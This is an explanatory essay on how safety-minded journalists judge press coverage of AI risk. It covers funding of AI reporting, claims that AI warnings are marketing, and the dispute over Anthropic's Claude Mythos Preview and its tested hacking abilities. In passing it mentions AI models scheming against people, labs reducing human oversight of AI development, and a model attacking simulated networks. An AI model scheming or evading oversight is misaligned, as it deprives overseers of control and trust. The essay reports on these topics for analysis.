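# How safety-minded journalists judge press coverage of AI risk

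## Who are these journalists, and who pays for their work?

Some journalists who write about artificial intelligence think that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and that this possibility deserves serious reporting. Several of them, including Shakeel Hashim, Kelsey Piper, Sigal Samuel and Garrison Lovely, have also criticised how the rest of the press covers it. They are not an organised group, and they disagree about many things, including what to do about AI.

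Three complaints recur in this criticism: reporters dismiss warnings about AI as marketing by the companies that sell it, neglect the technical evidence on whether AI systems are dangerous, and call worried people "doomers", an informal and often hostile word. Not all four writers make all three complaints. Hashim makes the one about marketing most plainly, an essay his publication ran about the political left argues the one about evidence, and Lovely has written about the people who get called doomers. A good reply to one complaint may not answer the others.

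Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Hashim uses roughly this definition in *The media reckons with AGI*, a December 2024 essay for the journalism site Nieman Lab. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people do. Lovely relies on OpenAI's definition in *Obsolete* because he thinks the usual talk of AGI focuses attention on what such a machine might be rather than on what it might do.

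Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A person can take catastrophic risk seriously while doubting existential risk.

AI ethics critics are writers and researchers who concentrate on present harms of AI, such as bias and labour abuses, and who often distrust talk of extinction. The journalist Brian Merchant, for example, writes in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) that AI will not exterminate the human race and that what the big technology companies are already doing is bad enough. The hosts of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 are harsher, and write of "AI safety" grifters in their notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026). These critics are also critical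 of the AI companies, so the quarrel over coverage is not simply between the industry and its opponents.

### The four writers

Hashim edits Transformer, a publication about the power and politics of "transformative" AI, meaning AI capable of reshaping society. He started it alone in May 2024, and by October 2026 it had a team of six. He was previously a journalist and editor at The Economist and elsewhere, and head of communications at the Center for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and a large source of funding for AI safety work. When he wrote the Nieman Lab essay, Hashim was also grants director at Tarbell, now the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for reporting on AI. He is now on its leadership team, and Tarbell is Transformer's parent organisation.

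Piper founded Stanford Effective Altruism as a student and joined the news site Vox in September 2018, according to EA Forum's *Kelsey Piper*. Vox had just created a section, Future Perfect, to cover important issues "through the lens of effective altruism", according to the introduction to her talk *Future Perfect*. She has since moved to The Argument, a centre-left magazine, where she was still writing in September 2026. The magazine's *The Team* lists her beat as AI, technology, science and politics. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) says that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic intend to hand most of the work of developing AI to AI itself, with less and less human oversight. She objects to this and wants the government to regulate both companies.

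Samuel wrote for Future Perfect alongside Piper. The two of them, with their colleague Dylan Matthews, published a list of forecasts for 2022.

Lovely is further to the left. He is a freelance journalist in Brooklyn who has written cover stories for Jacobin and The Nation and was a reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. He writes a newsletter called Obsolete, and OR Books and The Nation published his book of the same name in 2026. In it he argues that the AI industry is trying to replace human labour altogether, and that the only sure way to prevent this is to stop the project. That goes well beyond Transformer's declared position that there is a "non-negligible" chance of transformative AI, that it could pose large risks to society, and that nobody knows how likely any of this is.

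Some of these journalists and their outlets have ties to one another. Hashim and Lovely reported together on what they considered misleading claims about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Celia Ford, a reporter at Transformer, was once a fellow at Future Perfect. So when two of these writers agree that the press got something wrong, their judgments aren't fully independent.

### Why coverage is thin, on Hashim's account

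In *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, a January 2025 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan asked Hashim why there was not more news about AI. Hashim conceded that there was more than he would have expected a couple of years earlier, and that the big American newspapers had reporters on the subject. But from talking to AI reporters, he had the impression that they wanted to do much more than they had the staff or time for. He attributed this mainly to journalism's poor finances, which leave newsrooms unable to afford enough people. He also blamed the pace of change, since building an AI desk takes time and AI keeps changing quickly in the meantime.

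He also mentioned a different kind of cause, which is that most journalists do not believe AGI is possible soon. He called their scepticism justified, given how often technologists have promised to change the world, though he thinks AI researchers are sincere when they say they expect to build AGI.

These causes would lead to different failures. A shortage of money would lead to missing stories, especially investigations, which cost the most. It would not obviously lead to a dismissive tone, since an overstretched reporter could as easily repeat a company's warning as sneer at it. So even if Hashim is right about money, the complaints about marketing and about the word "doomer" need some further explanation. Tarbell's staff seem to agree. In a September 2025 fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center listed journalists' scepticism separately from underfunding, and said it was largely because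 they had not engaged deeply with the evidence.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about AI and reviews charities in this area, was unsure in November 2025 that technology journalism needed more investment or that people trying to do this work needed fellowships. He wrote that there was more technology reporting every day and that he never had trouble finding material. He would still have been content to see Tarbell get more money.

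### What Tarbell pays for

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022. The name honours Ida Tarbell, the reporter whose work on Standard Oil contributed to the company's breakup.

The Tarbell Center's main programme is a fellowship. Fellows train in AI and journalism for three months and then spend nine months as reporters in a newsroom, with Tarbell paying them. For the round that opened in September 2026, its *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, and up to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience. A year earlier the maximum was $70,000. CBS News, MIT Technology Review and Time have all hosted fellows. The intake grew from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

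Residencies give experienced reporters time to learn the subject. Nathaniel Popper, formerly of The New York Times, spent six months on one before joining Bloomberg as an editor, and Hashim's residency turned into Transformer. Freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world can also apply for grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for single pieces of reporting (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*).

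Tarbell's newest programme, which gives grants to whole newsrooms, is by far its largest, and at that scale Tarbell is no longer only a training scheme for beginners. In 2025 it planned a $500,000 pilot. By October 2026 it planned to give away at least $10 million by the end of 2027, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026). The first recipients were a reporting team at NPR, the American public broadcaster ($250,000), and "Machine Gods", a video show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose ($480,000).

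Several Tarbell fellows have interviewed Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher. He wrote that they had read the paper, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he had dealt with. His testimony is useful because he is in a position to notice errors, but he was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time, and he works in the field that Tarbell's donors support. Counting the errors in articles by fellows and by their colleagues would give better evidence.

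### The objection that they are an interested party

Hobbhahn's position is a small example of a general worry. If people with a strong view about AI pay for journalism about it, and some of the journalists they pay complain that others do not take that view seriously enough, the complaint may not be disinterested.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million for the center from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026. Of this, $23.1 million (89%) came from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which manages the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The investor Jaan Tallinn gave $2.1 million, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EA stands for effective altruism) about $593,000, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, $150,000. Coefficient Giving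 is also Transformer's main funder.

The other writers' ties are looser. Future Perfect is linked to effective altruism by funding as well as by its founding purpose. In November 2022 Vox disclosed, in Piper's article on Sam Bankman-Fried and elsewhere, that his foundation, Building a Stronger Future, had awarded Future Perfect a grant for a reporting project. Vox had since paused the project. Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been one of the movement's best-known donors. The Argument received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth, rather than for covering AI. Lovely's residency was with the Omidyar Network, which is not among Tarbell's main funders. The objection therefore applies most to Hashim, whose publication depends on the money, and much less to Lovely.

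The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes the case at length. The conservative outlet reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It also pointed out that NBC News took on a fellow, whose salary it didn't have to pay, a month before announcing major layoffs. The second point seems stronger to me because it shows how outside money can determine which beats a newsroom keeps.

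The review of topics is weaker. Its list includes deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres, which are closer to the concerns of AI ethics critics than to fears of extinction. The article also doesn't compare this coverage with what other AI reporters at the same outlets were writing.

The best-known complaint came from OpenAI. In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that the company had made legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting. The NBC reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's funders, appeared in the story. NBC added a disclosure. The institute's $150,000 is well under 1% of what Tarbell has received, but NBC should have told readers about it from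 the start.

Crosson replied that Tarbell keeps its funding strictly separate from its fellows' work and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He added that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. Naina Bajekal, communications director at Coefficient Giving, said the foundation is not involved in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars funders from choosing or reviewing stories, requires a disclosure in articles about funders, and forbids staff from owning shares in individual companies they cover.

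These replies address the worry that donors will interfere with stories, and nobody quoted by Tani or the Examiner gives an example of that. They do less to address selection. Tarbell chooses the fellows and sets the priority subjects for its grants, and in its appeal for funds it says newsrooms will fail to cover transformative AI urgently enough, partly because of doubt about it. Tarbell says it does not pick fellows for their ideology, and that may well be true. But a programme with this purpose will probably attract applicants who already think AI risk is important, and a firewall doesn't change who applies. Tani credits the fellows with real scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but still thinks editors should hesitate before taking in reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view.

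AI companies also fund newsrooms. OpenAI and Microsoft fund a $10 million programme for local news organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). OpenAI also renewed a partnership worth over $5 million with another supporter of local news, according to the American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026). This money mostly helps newsrooms use AI, whereas Tarbell's pays for reporting about it. Still, a reader who discounts Tarbell-funded work should presumably want to know about these arrangements too.

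A journalist's funding is a good reason to check a claim, because someone with a stake in the subject may select evidence or overstate it without meaning to. But the funding cannot show that the claim is false. For example, the source of a reporter's salary has no bearing on whether OpenAI made the legal threats that NBC described.

How much to discount a claim for the speaker's self-interest should also depend on how easily others can check it. Anyone can check Hashim's claim that journalists dismiss AGI as a marketing stunt by reading the published articles. His claim that Tarbell constantly sees important stories go uncovered for lack of resources rests on what he and his colleagues have seen, and it supports the case for giving Tarbell more money, so his interest matters much more there. Similarly, AI companies may profit from warnings about their own products, which is a reason to examine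 the warnings but does not settle whether they are true.

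## Does the press wrongly treat warnings about AI as marketing?

In his Nieman Lab essay, Hashim wrote that most journalists roll their eyes at AGI and that many call the idea of imminent human-level AI a stunt by technology executives. He thought they had misread the people who work at AI companies. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had told the US Senate that AGI was "an entirely serious goal" at these companies, and Hashim wrote that many insiders expected to reach it within two years. Those two years are nearly over. AI can do far more than it could then, but still not everything a human can, so some of these forecasts now look sincere but too early.

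According to the essay, newsrooms should stop dismissing discussion of AGI as marketing, greatly expand their coverage of AI, and examine what a world with AGI could or should look like, including how the police and the military would use it and whether governments are doing enough about catastrophic risk. None of this requires a reporter to believe that AGI is near. Hashim had granted in his interview with Filan that journalists' scepticism was justified. He wanted them to treat AGI as a hypothetical and ask how it would affect the economy, politics and the climate if it arrived in two years.

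Filan asked Hashim why the ideas of people who worry about AI seldom turn up in ordinary political reporting, even though magazine profiles of these people are often sympathetic and accept that they are sincere. Hashim answered that many journalists treat the ideas as interesting oddities, much like any other strange belief. If he is right, convincing reporters that AI researchers are sincere would not be enough to change the coverage.

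Articles that fit his complaint are easy to find. Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". More followed in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Richard Seymour made the argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and Marx (2026) made it in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. Ball wrote in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself has imposed the story of AI doom on everyone else.

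But these are opinion pieces, and others published in the same weeks argued the opposite. Two days before Seymour's essay, The Nation published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Zeteo had paired Marx's essay with one by Nate Soares, an AI researcher who thinks the threat is real. A handful of articles cannot show what most journalists believe, but these do show that the marketing explanation was disputed in the press by 2026.

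### Why a company might advertise danger

The marketing explanation is hardest to answer when it accuses nobody of lying. Serazio (2026) makes this version of the argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, starting from the sums that investors have put into AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings that could value them at a trillion dollars, and only an extraordinarily powerful product would justify that valuation. A technology that could wipe out civilisation could presumably also handle routine office tasks such as email. So a sincere warning can also be good advertising, and Serazio thinks it helps to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it to.

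In the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, some critics argue that talk of apocalypse also helps the companies by distracting from damage they are already doing. The linguist Emily Bender, whom the article quotes, pointed to environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The companies reply that they are warning people about an inevitable future and that safety is their priority now as well as later. The suspicion also exists on the right. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, and many of the industry's loudest critics would agree that it is self-serving, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

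The companies add to the suspicion by continuing to build what they call dangerous. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that if they believe their products might cause enormous harm, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they do not believe it, he says, they are spreading anxiety for money. He calls the practice "doom trolling" and thinks it is indefensible either way.

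There is also precedent for suspecting that a warning is marketing. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, a language model that it said people might misuse, then released it in full later that year. Companies have also sometimes made a product sound more frightening than the facts allowed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the document that describes the model's training and failures, contains an alarming story about the model's behaviour that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold. The card left out the human prompts and interventions that helped produce the behaviour, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026).

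This is a serious case, but parts of it are weaker than they look. Newport's dilemma is better as a criticism of the companies' conduct than as evidence of what they believe. People often continue with profitable work that they think is harmful, and a company may sincerely, if conveniently, believe that a less careful rival would take its place. One reader replied to Newport that fossil fuel companies had carried on in the same way since the 1970s. Another objected that those companies hid the danger, whereas AI companies publicise it. That difference is real, but it doesn't obviously help Newport. If businesses normally hide the harm their products do, somebody has to explain why AI companies would profit from publicising theirs.

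Serazio's explanation is that danger proves power. This may work on investors, but there is less sign that it works on the public. Serazio describes AI as deeply unpopular, and the themes he found in more than seventy television commercials for it included empowerment and efficiency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that the public's poor view of AI is a big problem. In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced, he denied that leaders' warnings are the main cause and blamed a decades-old distrust of companies and governments. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, customers' dislike of AI would be an odd result if companies had planned to sell it by frightening them.

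A company can also sell safety without appealing to fear. Fortune pointed out in a profile of Amodei that businesses want models that follow instructions and whose outputs they can explain, and that Anthropic's safety researchers study both problems. The company therefore benefits from a reputation for care, and would even if nobody believed AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Sincerity, gain and truth

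The dispute mixes three questions: whether the person giving a warning believes it, whether that person gains from it, and whether it is true. Any combination of answers is possible. A smoke alarm manufacturer profits from warning people about house fires, which are a real danger. A preacher who gives away his savings because he expects the world to end on a certain date believes his own warning, even though it is false.

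When Coxon's warning made the news, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, responded in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepted Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, because Coxon had worked at the two companies for about three years in all, but he rejected the forecast of extinction. Some of what Coxon said lay outside his expertise, and Marcus complained that the media rarely separate those claims from what Coxon was in a position to know.

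Hashim's best evidence therefore supports only a limited conclusion. If people inside the companies sincerely expect AGI, journalists who call the whole subject a stunt are wrong about those people, but that doesn't mean AGI is close. Hashim conceded that the insiders could be wrong, as others have been before them, and rested his case partly on how fast AI was improving. A reporter can check that progress without deciding whether anyone is sincere.

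The critics' argument has the same limit as complaints about who funds a journalist. Discounting a claim because the speaker gains from it only returns readers to what they thought before hearing it. It gives them no reason to think the danger is smaller than they already thought, and a columnist who goes from "they profit from this" to "so it isn't true" hasn't shown that the claim is false.

Some people who warn about AI also have no AI company's product to sell. Hashim named two leading AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The marketing explanation fits them only if one stretches it, for instance by supposing that the industry has misled them. But their independence does not make them right, and Bender, who is also an academic, thinks the companies' claims about how powerful their systems are remain unsubstantiated. Independent experts disagree even when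 they have no product to sell, so the only way to make progress is to examine what the systems can do.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It did not release the model to the general public, but gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

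Much of the coverage did the opposite of what Hashim complains about. In The New York Times, Thomas Friedman interrupted his commentary on the war with Iran to call the decision a "terrifying warning sign". Newport writes in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that other major outlets were also alarmed and that many people took Anthropic at its word.

In his Guardian column of 10 April, Hashim granted that Anthropic has an interest in hype, and two days later the Guardian reported on the company's publicity. A writer who dislikes the marketing explanation can therefore agree with a sceptical reporter that Anthropic stood to gain, but both still need to find out how dangerous the model is.

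The sceptics' first reactions were guesses, and Marcus, who had not used the model, presented his as one. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he cited a thread by Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity, and bet that the model was probably not as bad as Anthropic said. He still praised the company for holding back something potentially dangerous. He also quoted a friend who thought it impossible to tell justified panic from advertising and concluded that governments should oversee AI. On that view, a reader has reason to want outside checks even without settling the question of motive.

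Marcus soon became more critical. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he felt that "we were played". He objected that one demonstration was run with an important protection switched off, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

Newport reached much the same view. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 serious flaws. Mythos scored 83.1% on one well-known test and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, a difference he considered solid incremental progress. He concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them.

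Part of Newport's evidence was weaker than he realised. He described two separate experiments in which small, cheap models found the flaws that Anthropic had advertised, but a reader commented under his post that they were the same experiment, run by a security startup called AISLE. In AISLE's report, which the reader also quoted, the researchers explained that they had given the small models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints. Mythos had to search through whole programs. AISLE also has a product, so anyone who discounts Anthropic's claims because of self-interest should presumably discount AISLE's somewhat too.

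People who worry about AI risk did not unite to defend Anthropic. Within days of the Mythos announcement, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had made an alarmed video about the model. He later put himself at "50/50" in a reply to critics, *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* On the effective altruism movement's own forum, another critic argued in *Against Credulous AI Hype* that Wiblin's original account had substituted hype for analysis, and that better tools for finding flaws might help people to constrain future models.

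### What the tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no model to sell, tested Mythos in April and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In one set of exercises, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos succeeded on 73% of them.

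A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute thought would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it. It succeeded in three attempts out of ten and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Mythos failed on a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that, a month later, a newer version finished the first simulation in six attempts out of ten and the second in three.

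The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This evidence falls well short of supporting either Friedman's fear that any criminal could hack any major infrastructure system or the idea that there was nothing to report.

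The fullest review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which the research group Epoch AI published on 11 June 2026. It separated exploiting a known flaw from finding an unknown one, two abilities that most of the coverage had merged.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of how well models exploit flaws into a single index and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval runs from three to 13 months, but even three months would be a jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI explained why some people had thought the two models were about equal. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners, and others relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum. Those near-maximum scores may also have made the gap that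 Newport saw look smaller than it was.

The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may just have searched much harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thought Mythos's real advantages were probably fewer false alarms overall and better judgment about which flaws mattered.

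Newport was largely right that finding flaws was not a new ability, and Anthropic's claim of a leap in finding them remains unproven. Anthropic was right about exploiting them, and the word "incremental" was wrong. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that making them widely available would probably force everyone to repair software much faster. A journalist could not have reached either conclusion about finding or exploiting flaws by asking only whether Anthropic stood to gain.

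### The June release

On 9 June, two months after the first announcement, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus called the pattern "Scare, hype, release." Several people who wrote OpenAI's 2019 post about GPT-2, including Amodei, had since moved to Anthropic, and Marcus accused them of using the same tactic for seven years. He wrote that the world had not ended, that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply, and that the company had again played the media "like a fiddle".

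The pattern he describes is real, but it fits a sincere company as well as a cynical one. A developer that believed its model was dangerous might well give defenders a head start and then sell a version with protections. Marcus dismissed these protections as guardrails that Anthropic had tacked on. According to the company's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the version for general use was Claude Fable 5, and its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A reader would learn more from how well those safeguards work than from the timing. Because Anthropic had not offered the unrestricted model to the public, the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the April warning was false or that the company's caution prevented one.

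The rise in valuation is also ambiguous. The day before the Mythos announcement, news came out that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months, according to Wiblin, whom *Against Credulous AI Hype* quotes. That growth gave investors good reason to value the company more highly, whatever they thought of Mythos.

Warnings can also harm the company that issues them. Within days of the June release, the US government ordered Anthropic to shut off access to key models, citing national security (Wallis, 2026, *US order to Anthropic to shut down key AI models*). The order does not prove that the models were dangerous, because governments make mistakes and can have other motives. But a company that tells officials its product is a threat gives them grounds to restrict it, and any estimate of what Anthropic gains from its warnings should account for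 that risk.

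## Does the press under-report the technical evidence?

Most readers never see the results of tests on AI models, so they depend on journalists to report and explain them. Dan Kagan-Kans thinks left-wing magazines have failed to do this. Piper makes a similar complaint about one well-known columnist, and Lovely makes it about mainstream news organisations. These are complaints about different parts of the press, so evidence for one does little to support the other two.

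### The autocomplete argument

Kagan-Kans made his case in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026. He quotes a writer in The Nation who compared what AI knows to what a calculator knows, and one in The New Republic who wrote that chatbots simply predict the next word. He also cites a claim in The New York Review of Books that they "regurgitate and rearrange fragments" of older text, and one in n+1 that they offer pattern-processing rather than intelligence. The novelist Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Kagan-Kans traces the idea to Bender, who with three colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, meaning that they produce likely strings of words without knowing what the words refer to.

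This is roughly right as a description of the mechanism. A language model takes a passage of text and calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. In training, the model makes these predictions across a huge amount of human writing, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually came next more probable.

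But the description leaves open what a model has to compute to predict well. Guessing that "York" follows "New" takes very little computation. Predicting the answer to a long sum that nobody has written down before is much harder, unless the model can do some arithmetic. Kagan-Kans similarly argues that training on so many cases probably forces a model to build some representation of the world. In a Bloomberg essay that he excerpted in Obsolete's *What Happens When AI Schemes Against Us*, Lovely explains that companies now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal such as solving a maths problem or fixing a software bug. Such a model still produces one word at a time, but it is no longer trained only to predict what a person would have written.

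This does not prove that models understand anything. Bender holds that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot, in principle, learn meaning. Kagan-Kans points out that this is a philosophical claim, so no improvement in performance could refute it. It may be true, but it does not help a reader predict whether a model will be able to do a translator's job next year. He thinks many people who repeat the claim believe they are talking about what models will be able to do.

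In autumn 2025, the writers in n+1 predicted that improvement in AI, which they said was already slowing, would stall. Within weeks, companies released three models that Kagan-Kans credits with making AI capable of changing daily life. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about the limits of computation. The result implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is at least as hard as solving a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Such a construction is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model can only rearrange fragments of what people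 have already written.

So the magazines Kagan-Kans quotes were wrong, or at least badly incomplete, about what AI could do. But a few sentences from four magazines are too little to represent the left, let alone the press as a whole. He says The New Yorker, New York and The New York Times are much more willing to consider a range of views. The Nation, one of his four, later published Futrelle's plea to take the risks seriously.

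Kagan-Kans attributes the pattern to a split between academic and industry researchers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told him that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress have disproportionately moved to industry, partly because the computing power is there. Kagan-Kans concludes that academics have become too sceptical and industry too optimistic, and that the left listens mainly to academics. If this is right, a reporter who calls only professors or only companies will get a skewed picture.

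Brian Merchant's reply, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, pointed to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, successful campaigns against data centres, and public support for striking actors and screenwriters in 2023. He suspects that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate. His reply is a good answer to the claim that the left has abandoned the subject, but it does little to rebut the claim that left-wing magazines misdescribe the technology, since a movement can win an argument about data centres and still misunderstand the AI systems they run.

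Catherine Bracy, whose organisation TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, found Merchant's rebuttal persuasive but mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. In *The Critics are Right* she argues that it doesn't matter politically whether AGI is near, because AI is already reshaping society. She adds that nobody can build a political programme around a technology they have dismissed as unimportant. A historian commenting on Kagan-Kans's essay thought Kagan-Kans had picked the wrong academics. The historian wrote that people in the humanities mainly worry about what chatbots have done to education, a worry that only makes sense if chatbots work.

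### Ed Zitron's forecasts

Ed Zitron thinks AI is a bubble. He writes a newsletter that reportedly has 80,000 subscribers and has written for The Atlantic and The Guardian. In The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, Piper compared his writing from 2024 with his writing from April 2026.

Piper thinks Zitron's original case was reasonable, and at the time she found it plausible that AI was a bubble. In 2024 he quoted companies that told investors AI had made no difference to their business, and he argued that the technology would have to improve a great deal to justify its cost. But he also wrote that generative AI was at or near its peak and could not do much more than it was already doing, which turned out to be false. Piper reports that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-4 has fallen to about a thousandth of what it was, that about 30% of Fortune 500 companies have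 contracts with a leading AI startup, and that OpenAI reports revenue of $2 billion a month. By 2026, she writes, Zitron was relying much more on accusations of fraud. He suggested that OpenAI counts free usage as revenue, but admitted that he had no proof.

Piper wants "better skepticism" and gives an example. Epoch AI examined OpenAI's finances over the whole life of GPT-5 and concluded that the company earned money by running the model, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before the next model replaced it. A sceptic could build a serious argument on that. Piper herself thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic could both fail.

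The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed more of Zitron's record in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, and its revenue rose 22% the next year. He also wrote that Google's chief executive deserved to be fired for forecasting 500 million users of its Gemini chatbot, which then reached 750 million. Zitron's confidence troubled Luu as much as his errors, because Luu thought someone that sure should be wrong less often.

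Luu's review has weaknesses, most of which he admits. He got his list of predictions from ChatGPT, so it was not a random sample. He left out some that he considered empty, including the correct prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. He also expects his post to contain mistakes. Still, it would be hard to call him a booster. In 2022 he examined the forecasts of well-known futurists and also found them mostly wrong. He put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, compared with a supposed 86%.

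Zitron's record shows that a widely read critic was wrong about the technology. It doesn't show that AI companies are good investments, because a technology can keep improving while the firms that sell it go bankrupt, as many internet companies did after 2000. It also isn't evidence about news reporters, who mostly don't write like Zitron.

Piper's more general point applies to reporters too. In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (2025), she reviewed predictions about the year and found that people who dislike AI tend to assume it must be incompetent or useless. She doesn't blame them for disliking it, but thinks the dislike makes them bad at forecasting. She thinks others make a similar error when they expect AI to make everyone richer without much disruption because they like technology.

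### Progress that outsiders did not see

Lovely comes closest to accusing the news media as a whole of under-reporting the technical evidence. In November 2024 The Information and Bloomberg reported that AI companies were getting smaller gains from building bigger models, and a wave of articles declared that AI had hit a wall. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which set records on several difficult tests. Lovely (2025) wrote in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the following weeks.

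Lovely did not blame this on bad journalism alone, but also on the improvements having moved to areas most people never see. In June 2023 the best model did barely better than chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions, and by September 2024 one had beaten human experts. On a test of real software repairs, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Somebody who uses a chatbot to write emails would miss both changes but notice that it could not count the letters in "strawberry". Enthusiasts' claims need checking too. Time later removed a reference in Lovely's essay to a paper that MIT had retracted.

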